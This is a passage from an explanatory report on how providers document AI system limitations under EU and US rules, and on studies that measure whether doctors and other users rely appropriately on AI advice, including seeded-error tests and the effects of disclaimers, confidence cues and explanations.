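| Changes the provider planned in advance, if any | A planned change to the alert threshold, and its expected effect |
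| Expected lifetime, maintenance and updates | How often the hospital should install updates |

The company must also give its contact details and the computing resources the software needs. Where relevant, it must explain how to interpret the output and how to keep the system's logs.

A provider would struggle to defend "Performance may vary" as complete or clear under these rules. The requirement to cover foreseeable circumstances also helps, because a company could hardly call a hospital's use of a portable X-ray machine unforeseeable. However, Article 13 does not expressly require a list of untested conditions, and "when appropriate" leaves providers some room to omit results for particular groups. The instructions are also written for deployers, so even good ones may not reach the doctor.

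These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, delayed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it delayed them from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The law firm Cooley, in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, attributes the delay mainly to technical standards that were not ready. Providers can also keep selling a type and model that was lawfully on the market before the deadline, unless they change its design significantly. If the X-ray software is already on sale in 2027, the company might not have to meet Article 13 for years. The software would still need instructions under the EU's existing medical device rules.

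### What model providers must pass on

The company that builds the report-drafting tool depends on the language model's provider for information about the model. EU duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Digital Omnibus left them in place. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires these providers to give downstream developers documents that provide "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, and to keep them up to date. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt if they publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information, unless the model poses systemic risk.

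The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the documentation, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, architecture, input and output formats, licence and information about its training data. But it doesn't mention error rates or test results.

Model providers can organise this information with the *Model Documentation Form*, which accompanies the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Tick boxes mark whether each item is for downstream developers, the EU's AI Office or national authorities. Providers give developers their items without being asked, but the authorities have to request theirs. Developers get a description of how the provider cleaned and prepared its training data, but only the authorities can get its measures for detecting bias in that data. The form has no field for test results or known limitations. Under intended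 uses, the provider may describe either the uses it intends or those it restricts, in a recommended 200 words.

A model provider could therefore fill in every field for developers without mentioning that its model often confuses left and right in radiology reports. That would not necessarily satisfy Article 53, because Annex XII is only a minimum and the duty to explain limitations is separate. But a company that wants to know how often the model makes this mistake will probably have to test it or negotiate for the results. Since July 2026, developers have also been able to complain that a model provider has broken these rules, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. Complaints must give reasons and cannot be anonymous, which may deter a small company from complaining about a supplier it depends on.

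Documentation becomes more complicated if someone modifies the model. The European Commission's code of practice, *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), provides that a company that becomes a model's provider by modifying it has to document only the modification. This avoids duplicate work, but anyone who wants complete information has to read two sets of documents and work out whether the original test results still hold. For example, if a company retrains a general model on radiology reports, the original results for legal questions may no longer be accurate.

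### US rules for medical software

The United States has no general law like Article 13. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software that counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from this category if it meets several conditions, including that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images, so the X-ray software is a device. The FDA revised its guidance on decision support software in January 2026.

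Federal labelling rules require manufacturers of prescription devices to give practitioners the information they need to use the device safely, including relevant hazards, contraindications and precautions. These rules are much older than current AI and don't specify which test results to publish. In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance recommending that the labelling of AI devices cover the model's inputs and outputs, development and test data, performance and known limitations. The draft also included an example of a model card. FDA guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that wants a smooth review has good reason to follow it.

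A separate federal rule covers prediction tools that come with certified health record software, such as Epic's sepsis model. From January 2025 it required developers to give users access to 31 "source attributes" for each such tool they supply. These include its intended use, out-of-scope uses, known risks, how the developer tested it and how often they update it. In December 2025 the federal health IT office proposed removing these requirements as part of a deregulation effort, so a hospital should check whether they still apply.

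### What providers actually publish

The largest study of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It examined 74,970 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as of October 2022. About 43% had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the 32,111 cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation.

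Among cards with a limitations section, only 27.2% used it to discuss limitations of the model itself, and only 30.1% to discuss limitations of its data. Evaluation sections tended to report averages over the whole test set, which could hide a failure like the one on bedside images. Liang and colleagues detected sections by keyword, so they may have missed limits that developers described elsewhere.

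Later samples are much smaller and hard to compare. Mehraj, Cao and colleagues, in *AI Model Cards*, read 90 cards for popular models from four sites in April 2025. They found the intended use in 69, limitations in 38, evaluation results in 36 and possible misuses in 15. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked at 100 cards on Hugging Face and found evaluation metrics in over 90% and out-of-scope uses in roughly 60%. The two studies chose different models and categories, which probably explains some of the gap. The gap is also a reason to be cautious about completeness scores in general, because both "not for clinical use" and the long statement about bedside images could count as a limitations section.

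*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large AI companies on 100 indicators. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, which may be partly because this edition used new indicators and a different set of companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index is only loose evidence about knowledge limits, because many indicators concern matters such as energy use and training data, and the 2025 edition merged its separate category for limitations into a broader one for risks. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a good test score comes from the model having trained on the answers.

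Documentation for agents is thinner still. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety and evaluation information on each of 30 agents, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Twenty-five agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no public information about outside testing. Business products had the most gaps, with 66% of entries missing, compared with 44% for chat products. The researchers counted only public information up to the end of 2025, so business customers may have received more under contract.

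Even in medicine, where a regulator reviews many products before sale, public documents often lack basic information about testing. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, Eric Wu and colleagues (2021) studied the public FDA summaries of 130 AI devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, manufacturers had reported only retrospective tests, which use existing records. For 93, there was no public report of testing at more than one site, and only 17 summaries mentioned results for demographic groups. The researchers also trained their own models to find collapsed lungs, and the models performed worse on images from other hospitals.

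*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) found similar gaps in a larger sample of 692 devices authorised up to 2023. Only 3.6% of the public documents reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 81.6% did not report their age. If the X-ray company had tested only adults, a hospital with a children's ward often could not have learned this from the FDA's website. Both studies relied on public summaries, and manufacturers may have given more detail to the FDA or to customers. A hospital can ask for that detail before signing a contract.

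### Why providers write so little

Cost is an obvious explanation, and most of it comes from testing rather than writing. In the study by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 models, averaging about 40 minutes per card. If one bedside image in ten shows a collapse, the X-ray company has to review about 4,400 images to find the 440 collapsed lungs it needs to measure the detection rate precisely. A radiologist would need nearly 150 hours to do this at two minutes per image, and the company would then have to repeat the work for other conditions.

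Companies may also worry about sales. Suppose a competitor tests only standing images and advertises a detection rate of 96%. The more careful company has to report 94% overall and 76% at the bedside, so its product looks worse even if the two are identical. A buyer who knows to ask can correct for this by requesting the same bedside results from both companies.

The evidence on whether documentation puts customers off is limited, and some of it suggests that documentation attracts them. After Liang and colleagues added the 42 cards, weekly downloads rose moderately compared with similar models that did not get one. The models were free, and a fuller card may have made them easier to use, so the result may not apply to a hospital buying X-ray software. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses were considerably more transparent than those selling to consumers, perhaps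 because business customers ask more questions. They also found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. They suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one.

Fear of admissions probably matters too, because a written limit can be evidence that the company knew about a problem, though it can also be evidence that the company warned its customers. One way to manage this fear is to write broad disclaimers instead of specific limits. Liang and colleagues found disclaimers in 89.2% of the limitations sections for the 100 most downloaded models, but in only 11.6% of all such sections. That is consistent with legal caution, although the researchers think developers include disclaimers because anyone can download and use the models.

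Readers also can do little to check what a provider writes. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and recommended outside audits as well. An auditor could rerun the bedside test, but would need access to the software and to suitable images.

### When an update makes the document wrong

A correct document can become wrong when the software changes. Mitchell and colleagues give an example from Perspective API, a service that scores how toxic online comments are. Version 1 performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 treated different groups much more evenly. A website using version 5 with the model card for version 1 would be guarding against a problem that the developers had largely fixed.

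The opposite mistake, understating a limit, is more dangerous. Suppose an update to the X-ray software raises the number of collapses it finds from 940 to 950 out of 1,000. The company can truthfully announce better accuracy in the release notes. But if the software now finds 880 of the 900 collapses on standing images and only 70 of the 100 on bedside images, the bedside miss rate has risen from 24% to 30%, and the figure in the instructions is too low. The company would notice only if it repeated the bedside test.

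A product built on another company's model can change without any action by its seller. The model's provider may replace the model or adjust its safeguards, and the drafting tool will then behave differently under the same version number. Staufer and colleagues note that HubSpot Breeze selects the underlying OpenAI model automatically. A customer may therefore not know which model's card to read.

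Deployers also make changes. Hospitals adjust Epic's sepsis model with their own records, so Epic can't document one set of results that holds everywhere. If a hospital starts admitting sicker patients, the instructions can also become outdated even though the software hasn't changed.

Regulators have partly provided for systems that change. The Model Documentation Form has spaces for a version number and the date of the last update, and Article 13 covers changes that the provider planned when it first assessed the system. In the United States, a device manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve both the device and a plan that describes future changes and how they will be tested. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application each time, but it still has to tell users what changed.

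The limit statement for the X-ray software names version 2.1 and March 2026, which helps a little. If the hospital is running version 2.3, staff can see that the figures may no longer apply, but somebody still has to find out whether they do. NIST suggests documenting who is responsible for maintaining, re-verifying, monitoring and updating a system after deployment. For the X-ray software, the company could repeat the bedside test before each release, and the hospital could name a radiologist to check the new figures before anyone installs the update.

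## Measuring whether operators rely on the output correctly

Even if the hospital shows every doctor the full limit statement for its X-ray software, it still doesn't know whether they act on it. Asking them would help only a little. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system did follow its advice more often, but their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. Counting how often doctors agree with the software also gives ambiguous evidence, because a doctor who agrees with 95% of the outputs may be deferring to the software or may have reached the same conclusions from the images.

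### Answering before and after seeing the output

To tell these apart, researchers ask for two answers. The operator studies the case alone and records an answer, sees the system's answer, and then records a final one. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, set aside the cases in which the operator and the system agreed from the start, because nobody can tell from those whom the operator relied on. They define two measures for the rest:

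- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the operator starts out wrong and the system is right. It is the share of these cases in which the operator adopts the system's answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the operator starts out right and the system is wrong. It is the share of these cases in which the operator keeps the original answer.

Suppose a doctor and X-ray software disagree on 20 images. The doctor is initially wrong about 12 and switches to the software's answer on nine of those, so relative AI reliance is 75%. The software is wrong about the other eight, and the doctor keeps the original answer on four, so relative self-reliance is 50%.

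Ideally both scores would be 100%. A doctor who always switches to the software's answer scores 100% and 0%, one who never does scores 0% and 100%, and one who tosses a coin scores about 50% on each. All three pairs add up to about 100%, so a total well above that, such as the 125% in the example, suggests some judgement. The doctor may be good at spotting the software's mistakes, or may know when their own first answer was shaky.

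Schemmer and colleagues point out that if a system's errors are random, the operator cannot pick them out and does best by always following either the system or their own judgment, whichever is more accurate on average. Judging case by case helps only when the errors have a pattern. A doctor can learn of such a pattern from a written limit, such as the one on bedside images.

The design also differs from most real work. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people often see the AI's recommendation together with the case and never form their own answer first. People who have already given an answer may also be reluctant to change it. At the hospital, the green box appears with the image, so a test that makes doctors answer first could make them look more independent than they are on a normal shift.

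### Dermatology questions answered with citations

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Their AI system, CORA, looks up passages in clinical guidelines and a textbook and cites them with its answer. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, they answered alone, saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and then kept or changed their original answer. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

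Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse, so a hospital that looked only at the scores would probably be pleased with the result.

The two measures give a less favorable picture. In 171 cases the physician was wrong and CORA was right, and the physician adopted the correct answer in 110 of them, or 64.3%. In 48 cases the physician was right and CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31, or 64.6%. Physicians therefore gave up the right answer in about a third of these 48 cases. They also changed six right answers that CORA had agreed with to wrong ones, which neither measure counts. The two rates add up to 129%, compared with 100% if physicians had always deferred to CORA, which shows that they were not deferring blindly.

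Chanda and colleagues then split the cases by whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| **CORA right, physician wrong at first:** adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| **CORA wrong, physician right at first:** kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

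When no citation seemed to support CORA's advice, the physicians were hard to mislead but also ignored a lot of good advice. When a citation did seem to support it, they abandoned their own answer 77% of the time if that answer was wrong and 65% of the time if it was right. Chance could explain this difference because their own answer was right in only 23 of these cases, so there is little evidence that they could still tell good advice from bad once a citation looked convincing.

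The split can't prove that convincing citations cause physicians to accept wrong answers, because the researchers did not control which answers got a convincing citation. The physicians rated the citations themselves, after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already doubted their first answer may have read the same passage more generously than one who was sure of theirs, even though the instructions asked them to judge the citation separately from the answer. In that case, the doubt would explain both the rating and the change of mind. Wrong answers with plausible citations may also have come from harder questions.

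A better test would assign the citations at random. Chanda and colleagues suggest pairing right and wrong answers with supporting passages, passages that only match the topic, contradicting passages, or no passages. Their study also had no group that took a second look without CORA, so some of the gain in accuracy may have come from thinking about the question twice.

### A higher score without better judgement

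Average scores can also rise without anyone's judgement improving. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Their multi-modal AI combined two kinds of input, photographs and technical specifications. The researchers chose the listings so that the AI's overall verdict was right on 75% of them.

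One group saw only the overall verdict. Another also saw the AI's separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, with a written explanation for each verdict. (Two further groups saw one addition or the other, and scored in between.)

| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations added |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected the AI when it was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |
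| Right decisions overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The first two rows separate good advice from bad in a similar way to the measures that Schemmer and colleagues defined. They differ from those measures because participants answered only once, with the AI's verdict in view.

The second group made more right decisions but caught fewer of the AI's mistakes. Suppose people simply follow the AI on an extra 10% of listings, whether it is right or wrong. They gain 7.5 percentage points from the three-quarters of listings where it is right and lose 2.5 points from the rest, for a net gain of five. The actual gain was 5.1 points. In a yes-or-no task where the AI is right on a share $p$ of cases, following it more often by an amount $d$ changes the score by

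$$d\,(2p-1)$$

The result is positive whenever the AI is right more than half the time. If the AI were right on only 40% of listings of some unusual kind, the same shift would lower the score by two points. Agreeing with the AI more often can therefore help on ordinary cases but do harm on cases outside the system's limits.

When participants could see that the AI's photograph and specification verdicts matched, they rejected only 25.0% of its mistakes, compared with 37.5% when the screen hid the verdicts. They had no good reason to trust matching verdicts more, because the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts matched. Both verdicts came from the same model, so a match provided little independent confirmation.

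The evidence that people got worse at catching errors is weaker than the evidence that they didn't get better. On listings where the AI was wrong, chance could explain the differences among the four groups. The participants were ordinary car buyers who never learned whether they had been right, so professionals who get feedback may behave differently.

Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an AI that is right on seven of ten decisions. Someone who accepts seven of its recommendations could get all ten decisions right by rejecting the three wrong ones, or get only four right by accepting those three and rejecting three good ones. The acceptance rate is the same in both cases, so it can't show how well someone tells right recommendations from wrong ones. A rise in accuracy can't show whether they have become better at this either.

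The two measures can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw explanations with examples adopted more correct advice than those who saw explanations based on features of the case, but were worse at resisting wrong advice than those who saw no explanation. A deployer that tracked only one measure would misjudge the effect of the explanations.

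### Why estimates of harm differ so much

Two recent studies of pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, give very different impressions of how often AI leads experts astray.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided assessments, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone went wrong along with the AI. In 29, an expert who had been wrong alone got it right along with the AI. On average, the experts' estimates still moved closer to the true percentage.

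*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. Accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it. The pathologist was right without AI and wrong with it in only 32 of 5,264 pairs of readings (0.6%).

Both percentages are shares of all cases, including the many where the AI gave no bad advice, so they do not show that the lung pathologists were about ten times better at resisting bad advice. The lung AI was wrong in only 2.3% of readings, while the tumour-cell AI made substantial errors on about half the images. The table adds the dermatology study and counts only right answers lost when the AI was wrong. Some figures are calculated from the published counts.

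| | Dermatology questions | Lung pathology | Tumour-cell estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, share of all cases | 12.5% | 2.3% | Substantial errors on about half the images |
| Right answers lost when the AI was wrong, share of all cases | 17 of 736 (2.3%) | 12 of 5,264 (0.2%) | 38 of 560 (6.8%) |
| Right answers kept when the AI was wrong | 31 of 48 (65%) | 22 of 34 (65%) | Not reported |
| Correct advice adopted when the person was wrong | 110 of 171 (64%) | 473 of 797 (59%) | Not reported |

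The dermatology study had ten times as much harm per case as the lung trial, entirely because physicians were right and the AI wrong in 6.5% of the dermatology cases but only 0.6% of the lung cases. In both studies, physicians kept their right answer in about 65% of these cases. The close match is partly luck, since 34 cases are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 48% to 79%.

Even within the lung trial, a vendor could truthfully quote an over-reliance rate of 0.2% and a critic 77.5%, because the rate depends on which readings are counted and on the denominator. Guo and colleagues report that when the AI was wrong, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its mistake in 93 of 120 readings, or 77.5%. All 93 count as over-reliance in the usual sense, but in 81 of them the pathologist had been wrong without AI too. Schemmer and colleagues would count only the other 12, in which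 the pathologist had been right without AI. Those 12 are 35% of the 34 readings in which the AI was wrong and the pathologist had been right without it, but only 0.2% of all readings.

The separate readings also add some noise, because pathologists sometimes disagree with themselves when they see a slide again weeks later. In 20 of the 32 cases where accuracy fell, the AI had displayed the right answer, so something other than bad advice, perhaps ordinary inconsistency, must have caused the drop. Chanda and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their physicians gave both answers in one sitting.

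Researchers can also set the error rate themselves. Neither pathology study included planted errors, but Mishra and colleagues selected one wrong verdict for every three right ones. With three wrong verdicts for every right one, participants who behaved the same way would have accepted far more bad advice per listing. A hospital cannot use a harm rate from such a study without adjusting it for how often its own system is wrong.

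### People with AI compared with AI alone

A stricter test is whether a person working with AI does better than either would alone. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments. According to Mishra and colleagues' summary, the review found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone.

Those experiments involved older AI, but in three newer studies people would also have scored higher by accepting every AI answer. CORA was right in 87.5% of the dermatology cases, compared with 82.6% for the physicians who used it. The used-car AI was right 75% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the best group of participants. The lung AI was right in 97.7% of readings, compared with 91.7% for the pathologists who used it.

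This doesn't mean the hospital should remove the doctor. Both groups of physicians were more accurate with AI than without it. More importantly, the figures for AI alone hold only for cases like those in the studies. Chanda and colleagues, for instance, used only questions for which CORA classified the evidence it found as sufficient. The hospital needs a doctor mainly for cases the provider never tested, and a study of cases the AI handles well gives that doctor little chance to be useful.

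Reviews of the research are of limited help in predicting how a particular group of doctors will behave. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis examined, 20 used novices and seven used simulated AI. Researchers also report the two kinds of reliance differently. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some report them separately, while others add them together, take their ratio or treat them as two dimensions. A hospital that wants to know how its own doctors will behave will probably have to test them.

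### Running a test with seeded errors

A good system makes too few mistakes for the hospital to simply wait for them. At the rate in the lung trial, the hospital would need about 15,500 readings to collect 100 cases in which the software was wrong and the doctor was right. It can collect these cases much faster by seeding errors, which means deliberately including cases where the output is wrong.

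The test should use old images with confirmed diagnoses, on a copy of the software kept separate from patient care. Planting a false "no collapsed lung" in a live record would risk the harm the test is meant to prevent.

Suppose 15 doctors each read 40 images, and the software's output is wrong on ten of them, the same proportion as in the used-car experiment. At two minutes per image, each doctor needs about 80 minutes. If the doctors are right on 70% of the images without the software, the hospital gets about 105 cases for measuring relative self-reliance and 135 for relative AI reliance. If relative self-reliance comes out at 65%, the true figure probably lies between about 55% and 74%. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than this range suggests, because the hospital learns less from 40 readings by one doctor than from 40 readings by different doctors.

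The best seeded errors are ones the software has actually made, so the hospital could ask the company for the 60 images on which the software missed a collapse in the company's test, along with the confidence it displayed for them. The hospital should include false alarms too, or doctors may learn that only negative results need checking. Alternatively, the hospital could alter outputs so that half the doctors see a right answer for an image and half see a wrong one. This comparison is fairer because both groups see the same image, but an invented mistake may be more obvious than a real one.

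Each doctor should record a first answer that they can't later edit, see the output exactly as it appears on the ward, and then give a final answer. Two extra groups would make the results easier to interpret:

- One group takes a second look without seeing any output, which shows how much doctors improve just by reconsidering.
- Another sees the output from the start, as on a normal shift. If this group accepts many more wrong outputs, answering first was protecting the others.

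The hospital should also run some sessions under realistic pressure. Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts ten seconds per image in half of the assessments. The time limit did not change how often the AI misled the experts, but when they were misled, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19. A session on a quiet afternoon could therefore underestimate the size of the errors made at night.

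It is harder to decide what to tell the doctors beforehand. If they know that a quarter of the outputs are wrong, they will be more suspicious than usual, and they may work this out during the session even if nobody tells them. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to rely too much on very accurate systems and too little on less accurate ones. Resistance measured with many seeded errors may therefore be higher than resistance on the ward. Spreading a few errors over several longer sessions would be more realistic but take more of the doctors' time. A reasonable compromise is to tell the doctors that the hospital runs such tests and that some outputs may be wrong, without saying how many, and to go through every seeded error with them afterwards.

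To find out whether the limit statement works, the hospital can give it to a random half of the doctors before the test and to the rest afterwards. If it works, the first half should reject more wrong outputs on bedside images without also rejecting more right ones. Comparing bedside images with standing ones would be less informative, because bedside images are harder and doctors may be less sure of their own answers. A test with fifteen doctors would detect only a large difference, so several hospitals might need to pool their results.

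Finally, the hospital has to convert the results to the error rate on its own wards. Suppose 100 of 1,000 bedside images show a collapsed lung, and the software finds 76 of these and misses 24. Suppose also that doctors working alone would find three-quarters of each group, or 57 of the 76 and 18 of the 24. If they adopt correct advice 64% of the time, the software helps them find about 12 of the 19 collapses that they would have missed and it detected. If they resist wrong advice 65% of the time, they miss about six of the 18 that only they would have found. With the software's help, they find about 81 collapses, compared with 75 for the doctors alone and 76 for the software alone.

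That is a worthwhile gain, but about six patients lose a diagnosis that the doctor would have made without the software. The estimate is probably optimistic because collapses that the software misses may also be hard for doctors to see. If a change to the screen or training raised resistance to 90% and left adoption at 64%, about two patients would lose a diagnosis this way instead of six.

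## Showing limits at the moment of use

The hospital could try to raise that resistance by changing the screen, because a doctor on the night shift usually sees only the software's green box and percentage. It could add a general disclaimer, a tested confidence score, words such as "not sure", an explanation, or a description of the software's typical errors. It could also hide the result until the doctor has done something, such as record an answer. Researchers have tried most of these ideas, but on different tasks and with different people, so the results can't be used to rank the ideas.

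### A general disclaimer

A general disclaimer is a fixed sentence such as "This system can make mistakes." It costs almost nothing, needs no testing and applies to every case. Providers also have legal reasons to favor disclaimers. If a disclaimer works, it does so by reminding people to check the output.

*To Rely or Not to Rely* (2024) tested three changes to the advice a language model gave people answering difficult questions, some of them from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. On the LSAT questions, a disclaimer that stayed on the screen improved appropriate reliance the most, and it did not significantly slow people down. Of the other two, more elaborate changes, one highlighted the words the model was least certain about and the other removed the direct answer from its advice. Both reduced over-reliance but did not otherwise improve appropriate reliance, and people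 took longer with both.

The benefit appeared in only one of the two tasks. Unlike the participants, a doctor might read the same sentence every working day for a year, and would probably stop noticing it. Like the vague sentence in many manuals, it also doesn't identify which images need a second look. The participants were poor judges of this themselves. Their confidence generally rose more when they made the wrong decision about whether to rely on the model than when they made the right one.

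### Confidence in numbers and words

A confidence score can direct attention to the doubtful cases. Suppose the X-ray software produces 1,000 results. It is right on 96% of the 850 results that it scores at 80% or higher, and on 70% of the other 150. A doctor who rechecks only those 150 images, 15% of the total, looks at 45 of the 79 errors. But this doctor would have skipped the lying-down patient's image, which was scored at 97%.

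Displaying an AI's confidence doesn't guarantee that people will use it. In a 2021 experiment reported in *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked people to lower the carbohydrates in pictured meals by swapping one ingredient for another. A simulated AI suggested a swap and explained it, but was wrong about which ingredient to remove on a quarter of the questions. One version of the screen also showed the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever the AI was uncertain. The differences between the results with and without the percentage could be due to chance.

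Chatbots usually don't show how confident they are as a percentage, so users have to judge an answer by how it sounds. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; journal version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, January 2025) measured how well users do this. The researchers recorded the probability that each model assigned internally to its own answer, then showed people the question, the answer and the model's explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Each of the 301 participants judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o.

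On the multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy, and they were bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the models' internal probabilities ranked the right one higher 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations picked the right one 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The internal probabilities contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

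In a second experiment, the models began their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and the explanations varied in length. People were more confident in an answer when the wording expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, even though longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability, people's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

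However, their decisions did not improve. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and in 82% of cases they chose the model's answer. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Most of them lacked the knowledge to do better. A junior doctor who reads "I am not sure" knows to distrust the software but may still not know where to look for the air, so the hospital also needs someone for that doctor to call.

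The models in this study are old, and they answered only 50% to 63% of the deliberately hard questions correctly. Most participants were not specialists. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, confident wording makes clinicians trust AI too much, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

Verbal uncertainty must also be based on a reliable measure of confidence. Steyvers and colleagues used internal probabilities, which a company building on someone else's model may not be able to see. Asking the model how sure it is may be a poor substitute. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which four language models, like the human participants, tended to overestimate how well they would do at trivia, predictions and an image-identification game.

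### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to let the operator check the system's reasoning. If the X-ray software highlights the part of the image that most influenced its result, and that part is a wire lying across the chest, the doctor has a good reason to ignore the result.

The best-known test of this idea had a discouraging result. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw three cases with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.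 The table shows the change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points.

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The harm from the biased model was several times larger than the benefit from the ordinary one, and explanations barely reduced that harm. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so explanations may have helped moderately or done slight additional harm. A smaller experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, had a similar result. AI raised their accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Highlighting the parts of the scan that most influenced the AI raised it to 88.5%, but chance could explain that further gain.

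Language models can explain their outputs in sentences, which might be easier to check than a highlighted patch. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

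The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than the group with the bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's errors. Their data on wrong diagnoses give only limited support for that:

| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis was wrong |
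|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 25% to 31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 63% to 80% |

The ranges separate cases where the explanation was right from cases where it was wrong. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. Part of the gain from the step-by-step format probably came from GPT-4 making fewer mistakes when it had to reason in steps. The format kept an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this, but the advantage was no longer significant on the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong.

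The finding about the list of five is the more useful one for a hospital. The list came with by far the most over-reliance, even though it looks more cautious than a single answer and doctors are used to working through lists of possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make people feel the list is complete, so they stop thinking of others.

Explanations can therefore persuade without informing, much as convincing citations seemed to do in the dermatology study. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite earlier work in which a language model's explanations made physicians agree with diagnoses more often, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors. A hospital should test explanations on wrong outputs before adding them to the screen, since almost any explanation will look helpful when the output is right.

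### Typical errors and the 2026 nudge trial

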